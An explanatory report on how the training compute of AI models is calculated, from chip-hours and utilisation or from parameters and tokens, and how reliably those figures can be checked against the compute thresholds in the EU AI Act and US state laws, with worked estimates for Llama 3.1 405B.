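# How Reliably Can the Training Compute of AI Models Be Measured and Verified Against Legal Thresholds?

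## What is training compute, and why do laws set thresholds in it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training one of the most advanced models now takes more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by twenty-five zeros). Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written thresholds of that size into rules on AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the large-scale risks it finds and report serious incidents.

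The developer usually supplies the training compute figure, calculating it either from the chips it used and how long they ran or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Both methods involve assumptions, which can determine whether the heavier duties apply to a model close to a threshold but hardly matter for one far above or below it.

### What happens in a training run

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. The parameters start out more or less random, so the model's output is noise. Training adjusts them until the output becomes useful.

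A language model is trained on text, which software first splits into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. In the forward pass, the computer runs a sequence of tokens through the model to predict what comes next. It then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works back through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, which is called the backward pass. Finally, it adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error and moves on to the next batch of text. A large training run repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens. Each token requires a few operations for each parameter it passes through, so the total number of operations grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data.

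Developers train models in stages. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the large pre-training run as the foundational stage, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. In post-training, which follows, the developer trains the model further on narrower material, such as examples of good answers, or has it attempt problems and rewards successful attempts. All of these stages use computing operations, but how many of those operations count toward the legal total is a separate question.

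Developers train models on AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once. One chip would take too long, so developers connect thousands into a cluster, give each chip a share of the data or the model, and have them exchange results throughout the run.

### An amount and a speed

FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a stated speed of 312 trillion operations per second for numbers in a 16-bit format. One A100 running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds) would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

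At the same rate, one A100 would take about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a thousand A100s would take about one year. Real runs take longer because chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting and never hold their stated top speed throughout.

Some rules have set thresholds in both total operations and operations per second. The US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run and a separate one for computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second combined with a fast internal network. A cluster that sustained that speed would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

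### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers care about how dangerous a model could be, but nobody can measure that directly before the model exists. Compute has some practical advantages as a substitute.

Laws set thresholds in training compute partly because it correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its prediction error, and Heim and Koessler argue that lower error tends to bring higher capability. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and more people will come to rely on it. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold applies to companies that can pay for a very expensive training run and exempts small ones. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, because they must book their chips by then, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists and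 its users can't be counted until it is released.

The European Commission also gives a simpler reason for using compute, which is that it combines the number of parameters and the quantity of data in one figure. A threshold based on parameters alone can rank models in a different order. In the Commission's list of anonymised small models, one language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while another with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on far more data for its size.

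Training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, belongs in the EU's highest-risk class even though it used only a tenth of the threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that a finished model can gain capability by computing for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that later evaluation should determine what precautions those models need.

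That reply seems right, and Ansari also accepts thresholds as a pre-screen. But while a closer look can correct the mistake if a developer overstates its compute, that look may never happen if the developer understates it.

Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method exists for measuring training compute, but argue that the exact details are not critical because the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. This argument holds up well for the field as a whole. At that pace, the largest runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 in about twenty months, and a 20% error equals about seven weeks of growth. The argument is less reassuring for a regulator assessing a single model with a declared figure of 9 × 10^24, since an error of that size could mean the true figure is above 10^25.

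### The thresholds now in law

The European rules contain three thresholds. In the United States, the federal order is no longer in force, and the legislatures of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have taken up the subject.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities", and with it the duties for systemic risk | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
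| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission will normally regard the model as general-purpose | Non-binding guidance |
| Commission guidelines, modified models | A modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute | The company that modified the model takes on a provider's duties | Non-binding guidance |
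| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Safety and incident-reporting duties | Signed in December 2025; applies from January 2027 |

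The 10^25 threshold works as a presumption. The AI Act reserves its class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" mainly for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. A model above the threshold falls into that class unless its provider, the Act's term for the company that places it on the market, persuades the European Commission otherwise. According to the Commission, the provider carries the burden of proof and must meet the duties while it waits for an answer. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the size of the figure can matter even when everyone agrees that the model is above it. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, which is the route the ESM3 paper proposes.

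The Commission uses the 10^23 FLOP figure, only as an indication, when first deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't meet the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model can meet it with less than 10^23.

The one-third rule applies to companies that further train someone else's model. It depends on the original model's training compute, which such a company may not know. If the company cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant fixed threshold: about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. The Commission expects few modifications to reach these levels for now.

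The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores them risks enforcement action.

The EU's main threshold still appears to be 10^25 as of December 2026, despite considerable pressure to change it. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes this necessary. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*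 (2026). Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. The regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026 gave companies more time to meet other duties but, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes, did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models. An October paper, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), still gives the threshold as 10^25.

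It is unclear whether a revision should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler see two reasons to raise it. Cheaper computing brings smaller companies above the threshold, and experience may show that models just over it pose little danger. Any change would also affect which models are close enough to the threshold for measurement error to matter.

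### When a developer must know its figure

The EU's AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the compute threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever happens first. Because training at this scale requires reserving chips long beforehand, the Commission expects the provider to estimate the model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it at once if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

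So the first compute figure with legal consequences is a forecast, based on the chips the developer plans to use, the time it expects to need and the speed it hopes to achieve. Any of these can change during the run. A developer whose forecast stays under the threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, because later training can push the total over the threshold. The developer must state the compute in the notification to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it arrived at the figure.

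If a provider fails to notify the Commission on time, the Commission can itself place the model in the systemic-risk class and fine the company. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a developer that discovers a year later that it underestimated its training compute may have been in breach for that whole year.

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

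The Commission's AI Office began its supervision by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models in the systemic-risk class also received questions about their extra duties.

### Three ways for a figure to be wrong

Suppose that a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total, under the Commission's rules, is 1.1 × 10^25. The declaration wrongly places the model below the threshold. This discrepancy could have arisen in three quite different ways, and we can't tell which from the declared number alone.

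The developer may have counted the wrong things. Perhaps it spent 2 × 10^24 FLOP on having a model write artificial training text, and left this out because it thought of training as the pre-training run alone. The total would then be wrong even if every measurement were perfect. To avoid this error, the developer needs a clear rule about which computation to count, and the guidelines provide a partial one.

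The developer may instead have counted the right things but measured them badly. If it assumed that its chips averaged 36% of their stated top speed when they actually averaged 44%, that alone would produce the same shortfall. This developer is honest and has read the rules correctly, and its error is within the 30% margin that the Commission allows for estimates. To correct the error, it needs better data on how fast the chips ran.

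The remaining possibility is that the developer knowingly files a false report. It may know that the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and write down a lower figure, or leave out one of the runs that contributed to it. Clear rules and good instruments can't prevent this if only the developer applies them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported compute and had no independent technical means of checking it. Civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers made much the same complaint in an open letter, which Uuk (2026) summarised in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They noted that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

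## How is training compute calculated from chips and time?

A developer can calculate training compute by multiplying the chip time that went into a model by the speed at which the chips worked. The European Commission calls this the hardware-based approach, and its guidelines give the formula

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the number of seconds they ran. H is each chip's peak performance in FLOP/s, as stated by the manufacturer. U is the utilisation, the average fraction of that peak that the chips achieved.

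One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed image generator whose developer reported 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. These are chip-hours (one chip for one hour), so N × L is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission takes the peak as 300 trillion FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above its indicative threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. At 45% utilisation, the total would be 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold. Whether this model exceeds the threshold therefore depends on utilisation, the only factor the Commission had to assume.

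### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published nearly all the inputs. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), the model card for the whole Llama 3.1 family, reports 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the 405B model. NVIDIA, the chip's maker, lists a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100 in the 16-bit format that Meta used. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports utilisation of 38%, 41% or 43%, depending on the stage of training and the number of chips.

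- 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 1.11 × 10^11 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP, if the chips had always run at their peak
- 1.10 × 10^26 × 0.38 to 0.43 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The lower end is unlikely given these inputs, because the 38% comes from a late stage in which Meta trained the model on very long texts. That stage covered only about 800 billion of the more than 15 trillion tokens. Using 41% gives 4.5 × 10^25.

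Meta gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% less. Some of the difference probably comes from which hours were counted. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, and if the 30.84 million chip-hours include the rest, the estimate could fall to about 4.1 × 10^25. It is also unclear from the model card whether the hours include fine-tuning. Meta's figure is also an approximation, since it matches the shortcut of multiplying parameters by tokens by six.

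None of this affects the model's position under the EU's AI Act, because all these figures are around four times the Act's threshold of 10^25. They are also well below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, but some common mistakes are large enough to push even this model's estimate above it.

### Chips and hours

The developer's scheduling software assigns chips to jobs, so its logs should show which chips a run occupied and for how long. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company also has records, but its bookings and bills show what the customer reserved, which can be much more than the training used.

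Reserved chips often do no training while engineers repair faults, test the software or restart a job. In a 54-day stretch of Llama's pre-training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, roughly one every three hours. Because the chips in a large run work in step, one failure can force thousands of chips to stop and return to the last saved state. Meta lost less than a tenth of its time, partly because it automated nearly all of the recovery.

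Other teams may lose more. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, multiplies his ideal chip budget by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster problems. He calculates that 10^25 FLOP would take about 3.47 million H100-hours in an 8-bit format at 40% utilisation, so a developer using his allowance would book about 5.2 million. If that developer entered all 5.2 million hours in the formula and still assumed 40% utilisation, it would declare 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 1.0 × 10^25.

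The developer can avoid this error by measuring U and L over the same hours. It can use the total elapsed time with an average utilisation that counts stoppages as zero, or only the productive time with the utilisation achieved during it. Combining the total elapsed time with the utilisation of a smoothly running job overstates the compute.

It is also easy to use the wrong chip count or training time. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, but the Llama run used at most 16,384 of them, so using the cluster's size would overstate the total by about half. Treating the 54-day stretch as the whole run would give about 21 million chip-hours and a total of only 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

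The technology site Notebookcheck reported 39.3 million chip-hours for the 405B model. In Meta's model card, that figure is the total for all three models in the family. Using it for the 405B model alone would raise that model's compute estimate by 27%, to 5.7 × 10^25.

### Peak performance

One chip has several peak performance values. This complicates the calculation, even though peak performance looks like the safest of the four factors because manufacturers publish it.

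A chip's peak speed depends first on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each value. An H100 reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. A developer that trains in 8-bit can therefore accumulate countable operations about twice as fast on the same chips. The calculation must use the peak for the format used in training.

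The other difference comes from sparsity. Some Nvidia chips can work faster when half of a model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern, because the hardware skips the multiplications by zero. For this case, Nvidia states a peak twice as high as for ordinary "dense" arithmetic. Developers rarely train this way, so the higher figure is generally wrong for calculating training compute. Clark had to halve the 3,958 trillion FLOP/s that the H100's datasheet lists for 8-bit arithmetic, and he complains that the datasheet doesn't contain enough information to explain why.

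The table shows what each peak would do to the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B if the chip-hours and the 41% stayed the same.

| H100 peak entered | FLOP/s | Result for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense (correct) | 989 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | about 1,979 × 10^12 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 × 10^12 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

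The number 1,979 appears twice with different meanings, so a regulator who sees it in a declaration can't tell whether the developer trained in 8-bit or read the wrong line. The declaration needs to give the number format and state that the peak is the dense figure.

Even the correct peak may not match the speed a chip can reach. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes a training program for small computers, reports speeds for one large matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training, on several Nvidia chips. An L40S reached about 270 trillion FLOP/s, three quarters of its advertised 362 trillion. Two consumer cards, the 4090 and the 5060 Ti, exceeded their official peaks by about 3% and 8%.

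The choice of peak speed does not affect the result if utilisation is measured against the same peak. Utilisation is the achieved speed divided by the peak, so the peak cancels out when the formula multiplies the two. For example, a chip that achieves 400 trillion FLOP/s has a utilisation of about 40% against a peak of 989 trillion and 20% against 1,979 trillion. Errors arise when the two numbers come from different sources. An engineer may measure 40% against the dense peak, and a colleague may then multiply it by the sparse peak from the datasheet. Or a team may assume 50% on a new chip because it achieved 50% on an old one, although the new chip achieves a smaller share of its stated peak.

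### Utilisation

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives a typical utilisation of 20% to 60% of peak performance for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data to move through memory and because some calculations can't begin until others have finished. A developer that knows its chips and hours exactly but guesses the utilisation from this range could still misestimate its training compute by a factor of up to three.

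The right measure for the Commission's purposes is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the chips' combined peak. To calculate it, the developer needs the number of tokens the chips process per second and the number of operations per token. Meta's earlier LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100. At six operations per parameter per token, this comes to 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 47.5% of the A100's peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reports 49.5% for the same run, presumably because it counts some operations that the six-operation estimate leaves out.

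The developer uses the model's design to calculate the MFU, so an estimate with a measured MFU isn't purely a hardware estimate. If the developer measures the MFU over the entire run, N, L and H cancel out of the formula, leaving the number of operations that the design requires. The chips and hours add information only when the utilisation comes from somewhere else, such as a short test run or instruments on the chips.

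**Busy time.** The Commission's guidelines define U only as "the average percentage of GPU utilisation". Engineers already use "GPU utilisation" for a number that common monitoring tools display, which is usually the share of time in which a chip is running any program at all. A chip that is exchanging data with other chips counts as busy even if it is doing hardly any arithmetic, so a healthy training run could show 95% busy time and an MFU of 41%.

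If Meta had entered 95% for Llama 3.1 405B, the result would have been 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold in California's SB 53, although the model's actual training compute was less than half that threshold. The same mistake would raise the estimate for a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^25 and place the model in the EU's systemic-risk class. The mistake always overstates compute, because a chip can't compute while it is idle, so a developer near a threshold has a good reason to check for it, but one far below may never notice it.

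Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated calculations of the same result. It is closer to the right measure, so using it by mistake is harder to notice.

The forward pass produces many intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers have the chips discard activations and recalculate them as the backward pass reaches each part of the model.

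For every parameter and token, a forward pass takes about 2 operations (one multiplication and one addition) and a backward pass takes about 4, so ordinary training takes about 6. If the chips recalculate every activation, they perform a second forward pass, which raises the total to about 8, a third more than ordinary training.

HFU ÷ MFU = 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33

Both numbers are used in practice. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* notes that the formula for training time in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, uses 8 operations per parameter per token. The achieved speed in that formula therefore includes the repeated forward pass, so dividing it by the chips' peak speed gives the HFU. Multiplying the HFU by three quarters gives the MFU.

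The Commission excludes recomputation from training compute, so U must be the MFU. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes it, on the grounds that the repeated operations save memory but don't make the model more capable. A developer that uses the HFU overstates its compute by up to a third, enough to push any model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the EU threshold. The overstatement is smaller when the chips recalculate only some of the activations. It was close to zero for most of Llama's pre-training, because Meta had freed enough memory to train on texts of about 8,000 tokens without recomputation.

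### When one average is not enough

Large runs rarely keep the same chips and the same speed from beginning to end. If the number of chips changes, the Commission's rule is to apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number and add the results. If a developer uses different types of chip together, it should use the average of their peaks, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

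The rule doesn't specify how to average utilisation, and a simple average over time can be quite wrong. Suppose a developer trains for 60 days on 4,000 chips at 50% utilisation, then for 20 days on 16,000 chips at 30%, because the larger number is harder to keep busy. Average utilisation over the 80 days is 45%, but the second, less efficient period accounts for 320,000 of the 560,000 chip-days. Calculating each period separately gives the equivalent of 216,000 chip-days at peak performance, while using the 45% average gives 252,000, which is one-sixth too high.

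Using more than one type of chip causes a similar problem. If a developer uses 1,000 A100s, with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s each, and 1,000 H100s, with a peak of 989 trillion, the Commission's weighted average is about 650 trillion. If the A100s run at 50% utilisation and the H100s at 35%, the simple average is 42.5%, and the formula gives a total about 10% too high because the H100s have most of the capacity but lower utilisation. Weighting by the number of chips also assumes that both types ran for the same length of time. A developer can avoid both errors by calculating the compute for each type of chip separately and adding the results.

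The same applies when a developer changes the number format partway through. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for each phase's format. They add that in an otherwise 16-bit run, the developer can ignore the small steps that stay in a more precise format, since nearly all the operations are matrix multiplications.

### Why the JRC study prefers this method

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based estimate as the main method for regulators. It is simple, and any developer spending this much on chips will already be tracking them carefully. It also protects more of the developer's secrets, because a declaration of chips, hours and utilisation doesn't disclose the model's parameter count or the amount of training data. A cloud company could confirm part of the declaration without seeing either figure.

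They also argue that the method works for any training technique. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go, ran its network many times to evaluate positions before each update of its parameters. Counting one forward and one backward pass per training example would miss most of that computation, but the chips' running time includes it.

I think the last two arguments are weaker than they look, because both depend on the utilisation. If the developer calculates its MFU from one forward and one backward pass, the hardware estimate also leaves out the extra passes. And to check how the developer calculated the 41%, a regulator will have to ask for the parameter count and the tokens per second, which are among the details the method was supposed to keep confidential.

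The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, considers the calculation from the model's design more precise and often preferable, and suggests using hardware figures for a first assessment. It also describes a simpler hardware calculation that multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed and leaves out utilisation. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the realistic figure, so it would be a poor number to declare, but it is useful as an upper bound. A developer that has used fewer than about 2.8 million H100-hours in dense 16-bit arithmetic can't have reached 10^25 FLOP, whatever its utilisation.

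### Where the method runs out

A chip's running time shows that it was in use, but not what it was computing. If a rule excludes some kinds of computation, the developer has to separate them from the rest. Erben and colleagues point out that this may mean running them on separate chips, which can slow down training. They therefore advise regulators to avoid exclusions for particular techniques.

Training compute is also hard to calculate when programs share a chip. If one program trains a model in 16-bit while another answers users' questions in 8-bit, the monitoring tools can't divide the chip's utilisation between them, and there is no single correct peak. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak of the smallest format, a cautious choice that may overstate the total. They expect such sharing to be rare in the largest training runs because it makes memory hard to manage.

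This method cannot measure computation that another company runs on its own chips. A developer may buy training text generated by another company's model through an API, an interface that lets software send requests over the internet. The developer then knows how much text it bought, but not how many chips produced it, for how long or at what utilisation. EU rules count the computation used to generate such text unless the text is publicly accessible, so the developer has to estimate that computation another way.

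Very large clusters also produce more records than a regulator could reasonably read. Erben and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to have a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. They propose that regulators accept average figures for participation, utilisation and running time instead of a log for every chip. The regulator would need those averages broken down by period and type of chip to spot the averaging errors.

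## How is it calculated from the model's design, and do the two methods agree?

A developer can also calculate training compute without any record of its chips, because the design of a model determines how many operations each token requires. The European Commission calls this the architecture-based approach. The developer multiplies the number of operations in one full pass, forward and backward, by the number of full passes in training. For many language models this comes down to

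C ≈ 6 × P × D

P stands for the model's parameter count, and D for how many tokens it processes during training. One model on the Commission's anonymised list has 2.5 billion parameters and trained on 12 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 2.5 × 10^9 × 12 × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The developer can do this calculation as soon as it has settled the model's size and the amount of data, because it doesn't need to know the running time or the utilisation. That makes the rule convenient for the forecast that the AI Act requires before training.

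### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies one table of numbers by another. In the forward pass, one table holds the values that represent the tokens and the other holds parameters. For each token, the chip performs two operations per parameter, multiplying the parameter by one of the token's values and adding the product to a running sum.

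*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to counting operations, gives the general rule that multiplying an m × k table by a k × n table takes about 2 × m × n × k operations. If m is the number of tokens and the second table holds the k × n parameters, this is again two operations per parameter for each token.

The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass because each layer of the model has to produce two results, as *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. (Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, published this guide in 2022.) One result is the effect of each parameter on the error. The other is the effect of the layer's input on the error, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. Computing each one takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which brings the total to six.

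The rule omits the computation used to update the parameters. This update happens once per batch of tokens, so it adds almost nothing per token.

D has to include repeated passes over the same data. Another model on the Commission's list was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. A developer that entered 61 billion would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

The other mistake comes from software. Chips can perform a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction, which some counting tools, known as profilers, record as one operation. Epoch AI counts two, to match the way chip makers state peak performance. A developer using a profiler that counts one would declare 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.6 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest profilers to help with complicated designs. However, Epoch AI tried several for its guide, and most gave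 wrong totals when the count included the backward pass, though newer tools may be better.

### Long texts

The rule assumes that all the computation involves parameters. Language models also use attention, a step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. These comparisons need no parameters of their own, and their number grows with the length of the text.

Epoch AI's formulas for the parts of a model show when this matters. Let w be the width of a layer (the number of values it uses to represent one token) and n the length of the text in tokens. A typical layer has about 12w² parameters, so its forward pass takes about 24w² operations per token. Attention adds about 4w operations for each earlier token. A token has n/2 tokens before it on average, so attention adds about 2nw operations per token.

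Extra compute from attention ≈ 2nw ÷ 24w² = n ÷ 12w

In a model with layers 16,384 values wide, training on texts of 8,192 tokens takes about 4% more compute than the simple rule estimates, and training on texts of 131,072 tokens takes about 67% more. If a developer trained such a model entirely on the longer texts, the simple rule might give 7 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25. The gap is larger for narrower models: at a width of 2,048, even the 8,192-token texts add a third.

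The Commission's guidelines test whether attention is negligible by comparing one twelfth of the input length with the model's total number of parameters. This seems to be a mistake, because the calculation above uses the model's width instead. Taken literally, the test would allow the simple rule for a model with a billion parameters even on inputs of a billion tokens. More usefully, Erben and colleagues recommend switching to a detailed formula if most of the training uses texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

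### Inactive, frozen and reused parameters

**Inactive parameters.** The Commission limits the simple rule to "some dense" language models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of parameters. For these models, P has to be the number of active parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and 15 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the total gives 3.6 × 10^25. This choice alone decides whether the model appears to exceed the EU threshold.

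**Frozen parameters.** Developers sometimes train one part of a model and leave the rest unchanged. When Meta experimented with adding image recognition to Llama 3, for example, it trained the parts that handle images and kept the language model's parameters fixed, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The chips don't need to calculate how a frozen parameter should change, which saves two of the six operations. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations for each frozen parameter and six for each trained one.

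If a developer trains a tenth of the parameters, this comes to an average of 4.2 operations per parameter and token. Using six would overstate the compute by 43%. Counting only the trained tenth would give 0.6, a seventh of the correct figure. A company that adapts someone else's model by training a small add-on could easily make this mistake. If the frozen layers come before all the trained ones, they take only the two operations of the forward pass, not four, because the error doesn't have to be passed back through them.

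**Reused parameters.** Some image models apply the same small filter at many positions. In an example from Epoch AI's guide, a layer applies its 2,000 parameters at 40,000 positions in each image. At two operations per parameter at each position, the forward pass takes 1.6 × 10^8 operations. Counting two operations per parameter without including the repeated use would give only 4,000.

The guide gives 1.0 × 10^12 for this layer, which is 6,400 times too high, because its worked example squares the height and width of the image, while the formula in its table squares the size of the filter. A reader could not detect an error like this from the total alone, so Erben and colleagues sensibly want developers to provide the formula for each stage of training along with the result.

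### Several stages of training

A developer that trains a model in stages has to calculate the compute for each stage separately and add the results, because the text length, the number of tokens and the set of trained parameters may change between stages.

Fine-tuning on example answers has usually taken little compute compared with pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about 1% of pre-training, assuming 1,000 tokens per example, 16,000 examples per step and 9,000 steps. Heim and Koessler also put the usual share at around 1%. The largest share they knew of in 2024 was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The share has since grown in some models. DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason through problems step by step, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training.

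The simple rule fits this kind of training poorly because the model generates many answers and is trained on only some of them. Generating answers requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model generates ten answers of equal length and is trained on one, each token of the chosen answer accounts for about 20 operations per parameter for generation and six for training, or 26 in total. Applying the rule to the training tokens alone would miss more than three quarters of that total.

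The gap was far wider for the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Erben and colleagues estimated that it used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move, roughly 500 times the 10^11 or so it used to train on that move.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

The simple rule works well for an ordinary dense model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure.

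Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed calculation that includes attention, which gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. About 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and most of the rest used texts of about 8,000. The attention formula above gives a similar result. Llama 3.1 405B has layers 16,384 values wide, so attention adds 4% for most of the training and 67% for the long texts, or about 7% overall.

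The true figure may be slightly higher still. Meta describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens with texts of about 8,000 tokens each, followed by a stage with longer texts. If the roughly 800 billion tokens in the later stage are in addition to the 15.6 trillion, the detailed count rises to as much as 4.3 × 10^25 operations.

| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Simple rule, 6 × P × D | 3.8 × 10^25 |
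| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count, if the long texts are additional | up to 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Chips and hours, if a tenth of the hours were unproductive | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chips and hours, all hours at 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is less than a fifth above the lowest, and stoppages counted in Meta's chip-hours could explain more than half of the difference. Any fine-tuning counted in those hours would add only about 1%. Each percentage point of utilisation changes the hardware-based figure by 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so even rounding in Meta's published percentages affects it noticeably.

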